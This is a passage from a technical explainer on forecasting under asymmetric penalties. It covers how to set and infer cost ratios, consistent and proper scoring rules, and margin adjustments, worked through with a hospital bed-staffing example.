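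The analyst also has to find out what the percentage refers to. "95 percent service" may mean that the hospital has enough beds on 95 percent of days, or that 95 percent of patients get a bed. If the hospital staffs 106.9 beds, it is short on more than a third of days, but on average five patients in a hundred go without a bed. The patient-based target therefore implies a ratio of 1.7 to 1, instead of the 19 to 1 implied by the day-based target.

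### Asking the people who decide

An analyst can also ask decision makers to compare errors directly. The analyst might ask the hospital's manager whether one missing bed is worse than two idle ones, then three, then four, until the manager can't say which is worse. If that happens at four, the ratio is 4 to 1. The analyst should then repeat the question for a larger shortage. If the manager thinks ten missing beds are as bad as 80 idle ones, rather than 40, the harm from a shortage grows faster than its size, and the pinball loss doesn't fit because it grows in proportion to the error.

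Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, asked an estate agent who valued houses for their owners how much valuation errors cost. A valuation that is too low may lead the owner to sell too cheaply. One that is too high may leave the house unsold for months, and in serious cases the owner might claim compensation. After long discussions, the agent estimated the typical loss for a series of possible errors, and they fitted curves to these estimates. With a straight line on each side, each dollar of under-valuation cost $0.99 and each dollar of over-valuation cost $1.47, about 1.5 times as much. With asymmetric squared error, the ratio was 1.44.

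The two ratios are close, but they lead to different valuations. The price model's typical error was about $8,500 on houses that sold for an average of about $110,000. If errors are normally distributed, the straight-line loss lowers the best valuation by about $2,100, asymmetric squared error by about $1,200, and the linex loss fitted to the same agent's answers by about $800. So an analyst who asks for a ratio also needs to ask how the loss grows with the size of the error.

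The study relied on a single agent, whose losses partly differed from the owner's. Someone who fears a negligence claim will give a different ratio from someone who only wants the best price for the house. People may also find hypothetical trade-offs hard to judge. One way to check an answer is to work out its consequences. A ratio of 4 to 1 means running short of beds on one day in five, and a manager who finds that unacceptable should choose a higher ratio.

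### Inferring the ratio from past forecasts

If nobody can state the ratio, past forecasts or decisions may reveal it. A hospital that has had enough beds on 80 percent of days behaves as if a missing bed were four times as bad as an idle one.

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that the forecaster minimizes a loss from the following family:

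L(e) = [α + (1 − 2α) · 1(e < 0)] · |e|^p

The term 1(e < 0) equals 1 for an over-prediction, where the error is negative, and 0 otherwise. The bracket therefore equals α for an under-prediction and 1 − α for an over-prediction, so α is the same as the asymmetry level τ. The exponent p sets the shape of the loss, which is the pinball loss when p is 1 and asymmetric squared error when p is 2. The latter becomes ordinary squared error when α is 0.5.

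The analyst chooses p and estimates α from a record of forecasts and outcomes:

1. If p is 1, the best forecast is the α quantile. The simplest estimate of α is the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast.
2. If p is 2, the best forecast is the α expectile. The simplest estimate is the sum of all over-predictions divided by the sum of all errors, ignoring their signs. For the hospital, that is the total number of idle beds divided by the total of idle and missing beds.
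3. The analyst then repeats the calculation using information that the forecaster had at the time, such as the previous error. A forecaster who used this information well should show the same α whatever the previous error was.
4. Finally, the analyst combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Without the last two steps, any bias could be explained as a preference. Suppose the hospital had enough beds on 80 of the last 100 days, which gives an α of 0.8. If it had enough on 24 of the 40 days that followed a shortage and on 56 of the other 60, α is 0.60 for the first group and 0.93 for the second. No single cost ratio fits both. More likely, the hospital doesn't raise its forecast enough after a busy day.

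### What past forecasts imply

*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applies the method to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of predictions for the US economy. It covers 108 people who had each predicted the growth of nominal output in at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them under-predicted growth on average. In a standard test that assumes squared error, 29 of the 108 failed at the 5 percent level, which would usually lead economists to call them irrational. When the test allowed for asymmetric squared error, the failure rate fell to about 5 percent, which is what chance alone would produce. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, an over-prediction is penalized 1.5 times as heavily as an under-prediction of the same size.

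Guler and colleagues used a different method and got a similar number for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They adapted a 1969 test by Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, which fits a line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. If the forecasts are unbiased and efficient, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The ordinary test fits the line to the mean of the outcomes. Guler and colleagues fitted it at a range of quantiles, τ, and kept the values of τ for which the data were consistent with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

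One study tested the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts from 1969 to early 2000. The ordinary test rejected the forecasts, but the quantile version did not reject values of τ from 0.30 to 0.45. Over-prediction therefore appeared to be between 1.22 and 2.33 times as bad as under-prediction, which the study summarizes as roughly 1.5 times. That preference is plausible for a central bank, because forecasting a recovery that doesn't happen could lead it to raise interest rates at the worst moment. But the test can only rule out values of τ, and it leaves a wide range.

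The same method gave the opposite asymmetry for a US electronic component manufacturer in the personal computer supply chain. Guler and colleagues compared its forecasts with its shipments for 90 combinations of product, business unit and region, from one to twelve months ahead. The median τ was 0.8, so the manufacturer appeared to treat under-prediction as four times as costly as over-prediction. The researchers dropped every month with no shipments, including months when the forecast was above zero. Those forecasts were over-predictions, so leaving them out probably lowered the estimate of τ.

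Sales forecasts at a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands also lean upwards, but by less. Its software produced monthly forecasts from past sales alone, and a local expert in each of 35 countries then adjusted them. *Estimating loss functions of experts* (Franses, Legerstee and Paap, 2016) analysed almost 25,000 of these forecasts for 1,038 products. On average, the experts behaved as if an under-prediction were 1.40 times as bad as an over-prediction. The ratio was significantly above 1 for 26 of the 35 experts and significantly below 1 for none. The study's 2011 working-paper version gives an average ratio of 1.03 for the software's own forecasts, so the upward lean came from the experts.

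Franses and colleagues also tried to separate unequal costs from a habit of optimism. A forecaster with unequal costs adds a margin that grows with uncertainty, while one who is too optimistic might add ten units to every forecast. The researchers measured how each expert's bias changed with the variability of the product and attributed the part that grew with variability to unequal costs. At the 1 percent significance level, 15 experts had unequal costs and no constant bias, 6 had both, 5 had only a constant bias and 9 had neither.

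The separation assumes that the experts were exactly as uncertain as a simple statistical model, and that their uncertainty about each product never changed. An expert who was overoptimistic in proportion to the variability of sales would look like someone with unequal costs. Franses and colleagues also found that their estimates differed little on average from those of the Elliott method, but differed greatly for some individuals. For one expert, they estimated a constant over-forecast of about 161 units and a ratio of 1.15, which was not significantly different from 1. The Elliott method, which has no term for a constant bias, gave the same expert a ratio of 2.12.

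### Why a bias may not be a preference

A poor model can produce the same bias as a preference for one kind of error. Suppose a hospital forecaster regards both errors as equally bad and tries to report the median, but uses a model that runs ten beds too high. The forecasts will be 110 when they should be 100, and the hospital will have enough beds on 69 percent of days. An analyst would infer from these records that a missing bed is 2.2 times as bad as an idle one.

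The test in the Elliott method can detect this if the error depends on something the forecaster knew, as in the example of the days after a shortage. It can't detect a model whose forecasts are too high by the same amount every day, because a constant bias looks like a constant preference. Elliott and colleagues also warn that most participants in the survey made too few forecasts for the test to detect inefficiency reliably, so passing it is only limited evidence that they were rational.

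The standard test of forecast rationality assumes symmetric squared error. Elliott and colleagues show that a fully rational forecaster with strongly asymmetric penalties can have a 90 percent chance of failing it. They also show that the effects of a poor model and unequal penalties can cancel out, which can make a bias of up to 3.5 standard errors almost impossible to detect.

The estimated ratio also depends on the assumed shape of the loss. Guler and colleagues found in simulations that their estimates were biased when they assumed asymmetric squared error for a forecaster who used pinball loss, or the reverse. In the hospital example, a missing bed costs four times as much as an idle one, so the hospital staffs 116.8 beds and has on average 19.1 idle beds and 2.2 missing ones. An analyst who assumes asymmetric squared error will divide 19.1 by 2.2 and estimate a ratio of more than 8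 to 1 when the true ratio is 4 to 1. Guler and colleagues recommend asking forecasters which loss they used instead of assuming one.

Incentives can also bias a forecast. Lawrence and O'Connor (2005) asked people in a laboratory to forecast as if they were production managers. Each participant saw a diagram of how costly over- and under-forecasting were and received bonuses based on those costs. The incentives favored high forecasts for some participants and low forecasts for others, and the size of the penalties also varied. Participants adjusted their forecasts appropriately, which supports the idea that biases in real organizations can be deliberate and rational.

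The experiment also shows a problem with inferring costs from forecasts. The participants responded to their own bonuses, and bonuses in a real organization may not match its costs. Lawrence and O'Connor give the example of marketing executives whose pay depends on exceeding the forecast, which gives them a reason to forecast low even if the company would lose far more from running out of stock than from having too much. The computer manufacturer's forecasts might have a similar explanation, since a company that shares its forecasts with suppliers can inflate them to make sure it gets enough parts.

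Some forecasters may not have had any loss function in mind. The Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't specify whether participants should report the mean, the median or the most likely value. If the distribution is skewed, someone who reports the most likely value will look biased to an analyst who expects the mean.

*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023), an extension of the Elliott method, describes α as a parameter of the forecaster's attitude. That is useful for studying central banks or professional forecasters, but less so for choosing a score, which should reflect the costs of the forecast's user. If the hospital has always staffed the median out of habit, its records will give an α of 0.5, and a score based on them will reward forecasters for repeating the habit. Past behaviour is most useful as a check. If the hospital's accounts imply 4 to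 1 and its staffing implies 1 to 1, either the accounts are incomplete or the hospital is wasting money.

### How precise the ratio has to be

The hospital can manage with a rough ratio. To see how rough it can be, suppose the true ratio is 4 to 1, but the analyst assumes a different one and the hospital staffs to the quantile that ratio implies.

| Assumed ratio | Beds staffed | Expected cost | Extra cost over the minimum |
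|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 100.0 | 39.9 | 42% |
| 2 to 1 | 108.6 | 30.6 | 9% |
| 3 to 1 | 113.5 | 28.4 | 1% |
| 4 to 1 | 116.8 | 28.0 | 0% |
| 6 to 1 | 121.4 | 28.7 | 2% |
| 9 to 1 | 125.6 | 30.4 | 8% |
| 19 to 1 | 132.9 | 35.0 | 25% |
| 99 to 1 | 146.5 | 46.9 | 67% |

Assuming a ratio of 2 to 1 or 9 to 1 produces a loss less than 10 percent above the minimum, while treating both errors as equally bad produces a loss 42 percent above it. An analyst who can only say that a missing bed is "several times" worse than an idle one therefore knows enough to avoid most of the extra loss.

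The table also shows the danger of copying a service target from elsewhere. If the hospital assumes a ratio above about 38 to 1, it loses more than it would by ignoring the asymmetry, and a 99 percent target implies a ratio of 99 to 1.

Using half the true ratio does about as much damage as using twice the true ratio. Someone who believes the true ratio is between 2 and 8 to 1 should therefore use 4 rather than the midpoint of 5. If the true ratio is 2 or 8, staffing for 4 to 1 costs about 8 percent more than the best choice.

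Choosing between forecasting models can require a more precise penalty ratio than choosing the number of beds, because a small change in the ratio may reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020), some researchers therefore score the models at a grid of asymmetry levels, which shows whether the ranking depends on the ratio.

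### Ratios that differ between users and over time

People who use the same forecast often face different costs when it is wrong. Guler and colleagues describe how the University of Iowa's Institute for Economic Research forecast state tax revenue with a loss function that treated a shortfall as anywhere from 1 to 10 times as costly as a surplus of the same size. Given forecasts for a range of ratios, the people who set the budget can choose among them, since they know how painful midyear spending cuts would be.

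The ratio can also change with circumstances. Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann, whose work Guler and colleagues summarize, estimated the Federal Reserve's ratio in two ways. When they assumed a constant ratio, the penalty for over-prediction was 1.44 times the penalty for under-prediction on average. When they let the ratio depend on the forecast, it averaged 3.48 at the 25th percentile of growth, 1.97 at the median and 1.26 at the 75th percentile. If these estimates reflect a preference, the Federal Reserve was much more worried about over-predicting growth when the economy was weak.

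A missing bed might cost a hospital eight times as much as an idle one in winter, when neighbouring hospitals are also full, and twice as much in summer. Using a ratio of 4 to 1 all year would cost about 8 percent more in each season, which the hospital may accept for the sake of a simpler rule. If it uses both ratios, it should keep the scores in units of cost. If an idle bed costs 1 in both seasons, a day with five missing beds costs 40 in winter and 10 in summer. The standard pinball loss divides each cost by c_u + c_o, which gives 4.4 and 3.3. The average score would then give far too little weight to the winter days, when the hospital loses most of its money.

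### Weights with no cost behind them

Some scores have an adjustable weight that nobody derived from costs. *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (Zhong, 2026) describes a system that predicts how much the prices of six exchange-traded funds will fluctuate the next day. The system chooses and combines forecasting models according to their recent performance on a score with two parts. The main part is QLIKE, a standard measure for volatility, which equals y/x − log(y/x) − 1 for outcome y and forecast x. The second part penalizes under-prediction by adding λ((y − x)/y)² when y is above x, and Zhong sets the weight λ to 1.

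Zhong gives no cost calculation for this weight, and the weight doesn't mean that the two kinds of error are equally bad, because QLIKE is already asymmetric. QLIKE gives a penalty of 0.31 when the outcome is twice the forecast and 0.19 when it is half the forecast, a ratio of 1.6. The extra term raises the first penalty to 0.56 and the ratio to 2.9. The ratio is different for other error sizes.

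The extra penalty had the intended effect. When Zhong removed it from the scoring, the final forecasts' median under-prediction loss across the six funds rose from 0.0192 to 0.0223, and QLIKE on the most volatile tenth of days rose from 0.68 to 0.74. But he compared a weight of 1 only with a weight of 0, so the results don't show whether 1 is better than 0.5 or 3. He notes that the score is most appropriate when under-predicting volatility is worse than over-predicting it, and that it may be less suitable when the two errors are equally bad.

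To set λ in a score like this, a user can first decide how much worse one error is than another. A fund manager might decide that predicting half of the actual volatility is five times as bad as predicting twice the actual volatility. The penalty is 0.31 + 0.25λ for predicting half and 0.19 for predicting twice, so λ needs to be about 2.6. That weight gives the five-to-one ratio only for errors of this size, so the manager should also check the ratio for a smaller and a larger error.

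## Making sure forecasts and score aim at the same number

The hospital now has its 4-to-1 ratio and a matching score, the pinball loss at 0.8. The most common mistake at this point is to grade existing forecasts with the new score. Most of those forecasts are means or medians, because that is what most models produce.

Suppose one forecaster knows enough to reduce the standard deviation of her forecast from 20 beds to 16, and reports the median. A less informed colleague, whose standard deviation is still 20, reports the 0.8 quantile. The hospital's expected cost is 31.9 a day if it staffs to her number and 28.0 if it staffs to his, so she ranks behind him. Had she reported her own 0.8 quantile, the cost would have been 22.4. The comparison mostly measures which number each chose to report and hides who knows more, as when Gneiting's statistician lost to a pessimist.

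Forecast users make the mistake too. *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* (2016) uses the term "estimate-as-solution" for setting the order equal to the demand forecast. A hospital does the same when it staffs 100 beds because the forecast is 100.

### Which scores reward which number

Let F be the forecaster's distribution for the outcome Y, and T(F) the quantity she is asked for, such as the mean or the 0.8 quantile. A score S(x, y) is consistent for T if

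E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every distribution F under consideration and every alternative report x, where the expectation is taken under F. It is strictly consistent if the two sides are equal only when x is also a correct value of T(F). Gneiting points out that this is the best-forecast question read backwards: a score is consistent for a quantity exactly when that quantity is the best forecast under the score.

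To build a score that is consistent for the mean, take any convex function φ, meaning one that curves upwards, and set

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

Statisticians call scores of this kind Bregman functions. Under mild smoothness conditions, no other score is consistent for the mean. If the true mean is m, reporting x instead raises the expected score by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x). This is the height of φ above its tangent at x, measured at m, and it is never negative because φ is convex.

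Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and φ(x) = −log x gives QLIKE, the volatility score in Zhong's system. QLIKE penalizes under-prediction more heavily than over-prediction, but the best forecast under it is still the mean. An asymmetric penalty therefore doesn't necessarily raise the best forecast, and an analyst who picks QLIKE because under-prediction does more harm will still get mean forecasts. Zhong's extra penalty on under-predictions does raise the best forecast above the mean.

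For the τ quantile, the consistent scores are the pinball losses on a changed scale that Ehm and colleagues used, known as generalised piecewise linear scores:

S(x, y) = (1(x ≥ y) − τ)(g(x) − g(y)),

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if the forecast is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g never decreases. With g(x) = x this is the pinball loss. With g(x) = log x the penalty depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so a ward that is 10 percent short scores the same whether it has 20 beds or 200. Both versions reward the same quantile, but only the pinball loss stays in proportion to the hospital's costs.

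Weights can make the forecast and the score aim at different numbers. An analyst may want busy days to count for more and multiply each day's pinball loss by the number of beds needed. As with percentage error, a weight that depends on the outcome shifts the best forecast to that of a reweighted distribution, here one in which large outcomes are more likely. For the hospital, the best forecast would rise from 116.8 to 120.5 beds. Weights that depend only on what everyone knows in advance, such as the season, don't change the best forecast, because they multiply the score by the same number whatever happens.

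### Quantities with no score of their own

Some quantities have no strictly consistent score. The best-known is expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst cases, which banks use to measure risk and Gneiting calls conditional value-at-risk. For the hospital, it is the average need on the busiest 20 percent of days, which is 128 beds.

No score can reward honest forecasts of the average number of beds needed on the busiest 20 percent of days, as a small example shows. Suppose Hospital A always needs 130 beds, while Hospital B needs 100 on nine days out of ten and 160 on the tenth. The average for the busiest 20 percent of days is 130 at both hospitals, since B's is (160 + 100)/2. A score that rewarded honest forecasts would therefore have its lowest expected value at 130 for each hospital. It would also be lowest at 130 for a forecaster who thinks she is equally likely to be forecasting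 for either one, because her expected score is the average of the other two. But her correct forecast is 137.5, because the top 20 percent of the combined distribution consists of 5 percent at 160 and 15 percent at 130.

The variance fails the same test. Two forecasts that each put all their probability on a single number have zero variance, but a mixture of them has positive variance if those numbers differ.

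Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it has a strictly consistent score. Gneiting left open how to compare forecasts of expected shortfall, the average of the worst cases. Fissler and Ziegel later proved that expected shortfall is elicitable together with the quantile at which those cases begin, as Brehmer (2017) recounts in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*. The variance is likewise elicitable together with the mean. A hospital that wants to know how bad its worst days will be should therefore ask for both the 0.8 quantile and the average above it, and score the pair.

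### Two ways to ask

The user can either announce the score in advance or name an elicitable quantity and use a score that is consistent for it. The hospital could announce that each missing bed adds 4 to the penalty and each idle bed adds 1, or it could ask how many beds will be enough on four days out of five. Both lead to a forecast of 116.8 beds. Announcing the score also works for unusual penalties whose best forecast has no familiar name, such as the outpatient clinic's mixture of shares and root mean squares, but it leaves the forecasters with more arithmetic. Asking for a named quantity is easier to explain, and people who never see the score can still understand the forecasts.

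Many organisations report several accuracy measures side by side. Gneiting has no objection as long as every measure is consistent for the same quantity. He argues that if a contest uses measures that are consistent for different quantities, entrants should be allowed to submit a different forecast for each.

Forecasters can also report a full probability distribution. A score for distributions is proper if a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one she believes in. Any consistent score can be turned into a proper one. For example, the hospital can score each reported distribution by applying the pinball loss to its 0.8 quantile.

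### Using forecasts made for another purpose

Often the forecasts already exist and nobody can ask for them again. If they are distributions, the user can calculate the best action from each one. If they are single numbers, the user can add a margin taken from past errors:

adjusted forecast = x + the τ quantile of past errors, with each error equal to outcome minus forecast.

The errors must keep their signs. Some popular methods use absolute errors, which gives equal margins above and below the forecast. Equal margins are right only if the errors are symmetric.

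Suppose the hospital's median forecasts had these errors on ten past days, in sorted order: −31, −22, −14, −9, −3, 2, 8, 13, 19, 34. Any margin between 13 and 19 gives the lowest total cost over those days, because it would have covered the need on eight of the ten. The usual interpolation rule gives 14.2, so the hospital adds 14 beds to its forecast for each of the next five days. The last column shows the margin that would have been best for those five days, which nobody could have known beforehand.

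| Error before adjustment | Cost with no margin | Cost with 14 extra beds | Cost with 19 extra beds (hindsight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 64 | 44 |
| −16 | 16 | 30 | 35 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 | 14 |
| −24 | 24 | 38 | 43 |
| 19 | 76 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 256 | 161 | 136 |

The result is 161, but an analyst who estimated the margin on the same five days she scored would report 136 and promise savings the hospital won't see. The gap shrinks as the record of past errors grows. If the errors are roughly normal and their spread is stable, a margin estimated from ten past errors costs about 10 percent more on average than the ideal one. With thirty errors the extra cost is about 3 percent, and with a hundred about 1 percent.

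The margin also makes costs steadier. *Inequality for the variance of an asymmetric loss* (Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Hori, 2023) proves that the best constant margin reduces the variance of the cost as well as its average. Its motivating example is a buyer of electricity who pays for both surplus and shortage. The proof assumes that errors are symmetric and that larger errors are no more likely than smaller ones. In the hospital example, the standard deviation of the daily cost falls from about 43 to 23.

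Adjusting each model before comparing them can change how they compare. *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems* (Hernández-Orallo, 2012) gives the errors of three models on the same ten cases. The table shows their scores with penalties of 4 to 1, before and after adding the constant margin that works best for each model. The margins are fitted to the same ten cases, so the adjusted scores are optimistic for all three models.

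| Model | Mean absolute error | Total cost as reported | Total cost after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 15.3 | 15.3 |

Model 3 has the largest absolute error but by far the lowest penalty as reported, because its forecasts are already high by about the right amount. Once the other models' forecasts are also raised by a margin, Model 2 has a lower penalty than Model 3. Model 2's errors vary the most of the three, but much of that variation comes from one large over-prediction, which is penalized only a quarter as heavily as an under-prediction of the same size.

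### How well the adjustment works in practice

Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*. Using 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and three standard forecasting models, they replaced the bell curves that the software normally puts around its forecasts with distributions built from past errors. Adding quantiles of signed errors improved the continuous ranked probability score, which averages pinball losses over all quantile levels, by 1.8 to 3.5 percent, depending on the model and the kind of error. More elaborate versions improved it by up to 4.6 percent.

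They also compared two sources of errors. In-sample errors are the differences between the training data and the model's fit to that data. Out-of-sample errors come from refitting the model each month and forecasting the next. In-sample errors did better in 11 of 12 comparisons and needed roughly 200 times less computing, although forecasters usually trust out-of-sample errors more. For each forecast, both kinds used only months up to the date it was made, so neither included the outcome being scored. The result probably depends on the models, which have few parameters and had more than 300 months of data, and on a correction that scaled the in-sample errors to the model's own estimate of its future uncertainty. A flexible machine learning model that nearly memorises its training data would have in-sample errors that are far too small.

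A constant margin becomes wrong when conditions change, as the table of quiet and uncertain days showed for the hospital. One remedy is to keep re-estimating it. The system in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) forecasts nine quantiles of the next day's electricity prices and shifts each one by the matching quantile of its errors over the previous 30 days. If a model's 0.8 quantile is right, four fifths of prices fall at or below it and the shift is close to zero, so the size of the shift also measures how far off the model was.

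*Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Amazon has tried for adjusting forecasts to the cost of errors. It starts with a week-ahead forecast of parcel volumes for each delivery station in Europe. It then estimates the cost per parcel of forecasting too high or too low at each station, and shifts the station's forecast to the quantile those costs imply. The costs vary widely between stations. German stations near the Swiss border, for example, pay higher wages, so overstaffing costs more there and it is safer to forecast too low than too high. The method assumes that forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, then corrects for any bias or wrong cost estimate that past results show.

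In a backtest on 2024, the adjustment saved $5.1 million of the $25.7 million that perfect forecasts would have saved. No adjustment could have saved the full amount, because a margin can't remove uncertainty. The team also seems to have chosen how heavily to weight recent costs by testing on 2024 itself, which would overstate the savings, but that weighting accounts for only $0.2 million of them.

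### Adjusting or retraining

The alternative is to train a new model on the asymmetric loss, so that it produces the 0.8 quantile directly. This avoids the two-step method, in which, *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* argues, errors in estimating demand compound with errors in the model that turns demand into an order. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) also notes that when the steps are separate, a better forecast does not guarantee a better decision.

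A retrained model can also adjust for differences that a constant margin can't. If Mondays are harder to predict than Thursdays, a model trained on pinball loss can leave a wider margin on Mondays, provided the day of the week is one of its inputs.

The practical arguments mostly favour adjusting a forecast after training rather than training the model with a custom loss. Hernández-Orallo notes that many methods can't accept a custom loss, that retraining requires the organisation to keep the training data, and that some uses need a stable, validated model. A model trained for one quantile also serves only one cost ratio. *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024), which corrects quantile forecasts in a similar way, acknowledges that its model may need retraining whenever costs change. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions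 with Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a separate demand forecast lets a retailer simulate different ordering policies and plan further ahead without tying the forecast to each wholesaler's delivery schedule.

Whether to fit a model directly to the decision's cost, or to fit a distribution first and then choose the best action, depends partly on whether the assumed family of distributions is right. Earlier work had found that the direct method does better when the family is wrong. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the family is right and data are plentiful, the two-step method is more likely to keep excess cost below any given level.

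If the hospital's need really is normal, it can estimate the 0.8 quantile from the mean and standard deviation, which use every day's data in full. Minimising the pinball loss directly, with no other inputs, gives the 0.8 quantile of past needs, which requires about 50 percent more days of data for the same precision. But if the need follows the skewed gamma distribution with a mean of 2 from the coherence example, the normal formula gives 3.19 when the true 0.8 quantile is 2.99, and more data won't remove that error.

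A reasonable default is therefore to keep a good predictive distribution and read off the quantile each user needs. Retraining is worthwhile when the costs are stable, the software supports the loss, and checks on past data show that the distribution is wrong in the region that matters for the decision.

### When a score built for a decision rewards the wrong report

Designing a score around a decision does not make it consistent. The Weighted Contextual Interval Score, which Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) proposed in *When are predictions useful?*, is a clear case, and its designers say so themselves. They wanted to judge whether forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations could have helped anyone. The score starts from a tolerance δ, the size of error beyond which a forecast is useless. For a single number x, the penalty is

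min(|x − y| / δ, 1).

A perfect forecast scores 0, and any error of δ or more scores 1. In the study of 42 Maryland hospitals, δ was the number of beds each hospital could typically add or remove before the forecast day, calculated as the hospital's average daily change in capacity multiplied by the number of days ahead. The reasoning is that a hospital can recover from an error of that size, and that beyond δ, larger errors waste no more than smaller ones.

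For a forecast given as intervals, each interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α gets the penalty

min([(α/2) × width + distance by which the outcome missed the interval] / δ, 1).

The full score averages these penalties and the penalty for the median. Without the cap and the division by δ, it would closely resemble the weighted interval score, a proper score that *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) recommends for epidemic forecasts. Both scores penalize ten missing beds and ten idle beds equally, so neither would suit the hospital's 4 to 1 costs as it stands.

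The cap makes the score improper. Under uncapped absolute error, a forecaster's best report is their true median because outcomes on either side count equally, however far away they are. With the cap, outcomes more than δ away no longer affect which report is best, so the best report moves to where outcomes are most tightly clustered.

Early in a wave, a forecaster might consider five outcomes equally likely for next week's need: 100, 100, 140, 160 and 180 beds. The median is 140. With δ set at 10, reporting 140 receives the maximum penalty of 1 in four cases out of five, an average of 0.8. Reporting 100 receives it in three, an average of 0.6. A forecaster competing on this score would therefore report 100, even though the need is more likely to be 140 or higher.

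The intervals have the same problem. The forecaster's honest 50 percent interval runs from 100 to 160. Its width alone contributes 0.25 × 60, or 15, which exceeds δ, so it gets the full penalty of 1 even when the outcome falls inside. An interval from 100 to 100 gets an average penalty of only 0.6, so the forecaster scores better by claiming a certainty they don't have.

Marshall and colleagues reply that they meant the score for looking back on past forecasts. They warn against using it in contests or for building combined forecasts, where entrants could game it, and recommend keeping the weighted interval score for those purposes. This is a fair defence against the gaming concern, since nobody can tailor a forecast to a score that did not exist at the time. It also suits their main use of the score, which was to follow one combined forecast across US states and show that its usefulness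 fell sharply during surges and declines. The defence is weaker for comparing two models after the event, because the score would still favour a habitually overconfident model over one whose forecasts reflected its uncertainty.

A hospital whose losses stop growing past some point can still encourage honest forecasts. It can ask each forecaster for a full probability distribution, use the capped losses to find the number of beds with the lowest expected cost under that distribution, and score the forecaster by what that number would have cost.

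## Scoring whole probability distributions with unequal penalties

One predictive distribution can serve users who face very different penalties for over- and under-prediction, because each can use a different quantile. But the distribution leads to losses only when someone acts on it, so a score that reflects those losses has to include the action.

### From a loss to a score

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, set out a general recipe with three steps:

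1. Write down the loss s(x, y) from taking action x when the outcome turns out to be y.
2. For a forecast F, find the action x_F that has the lowest expected loss if F is right.
3. When the outcome is known, charge the forecaster the loss from that action, so that S(F, y) = s(x_F, y).

The hospital's best action is to staff 116.8 beds. On a day when it needs 127, the forecaster's score is 4 × 10.2 = 40.8. On a day when it needs 107, the score is 9.8.

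A score built this way is always proper. Suppose a forecaster believes F and considers reporting a different distribution, G. Then

E_F[S(F, Y)] = min over x of E_F[s(x, Y)] ≤ E_F[s(x_G, Y)] = E_F[S(G, Y)].

The inequality holds because the minimum is taken over all available actions, including x_G. This is true for a loss of any shape, so the hospital can include caps, tolerance bands or a jump in cost at 120 beds. However, forecasts that lead to the same action get the same score. For this hospital, that includes every distribution with a 0.8 quantile of 116.8 beds, however wrong the rest of the distribution is.

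The newsvendor problem gives the pinball loss. If a hospital staffs x beds and needs y, and each staffed bed costs C and each missing bed costs L, the loss is Cx + L × max(0, y − x). Subtracting Cy, the hospital's cost with perfect foresight, leaves L − C for each missing bed and C for each idle one, which is L times the pinball loss at τ = 1 − C/L. The subtraction doesn't affect any comparison because Cy depends only on the outcome. With the nursing costs used earlier, 300 euros for a planned shift and 1,500 for an agency nurse, τ is 0.8.

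This method needs a complete distribution, but forecasters often supply only part of one. The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of research teams, asked for 23 quantiles. A hospital that penalizes under-prediction six times as heavily as over-prediction needs the 0.857 quantile, which is not one of the 23, so it has to interpolate. Gerding and colleagues show that the score stays proper if forecasters know the interpolation rule in advance, but not if the analyst applies it afterwards. They suggest announcing the score and asking forecasters to submit actions directly.

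The second step also assumes that the user relies on the forecast alone. Gerding and colleagues use this assumption only for grading, since real officials combine forecasts with other information. The score therefore doesn't measure how much a forecast adds to what an official already knows.

### The users behind CRPS and WIS

Scores for a single decision can be very coarse. In the overflow ward example, the hospital opens the ward when the chance of needing more than 120 beds is above 0.2. Forecasts of 0.16 and 0.01 both keep it shut, so they always get the same score. The most common scores for distributions are more sensitive because they average over many decisions.

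The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, has two equivalent forms:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(u) − 1(y ≤ u))² du = 2 ∫₀¹ (pinball loss of the τ quantile at level τ) dτ.

The first form measures the gap between the forecast's curve F and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The second form is an average over imaginary users. Each level τ is the right one for a user whose cost ratio is τ/(1 − τ), and CRPS gives every level the same weight. Over-prediction is the worse error for half of these users, and only 22 percent have a ratio between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, the range in which our hospital might plausibly fall.

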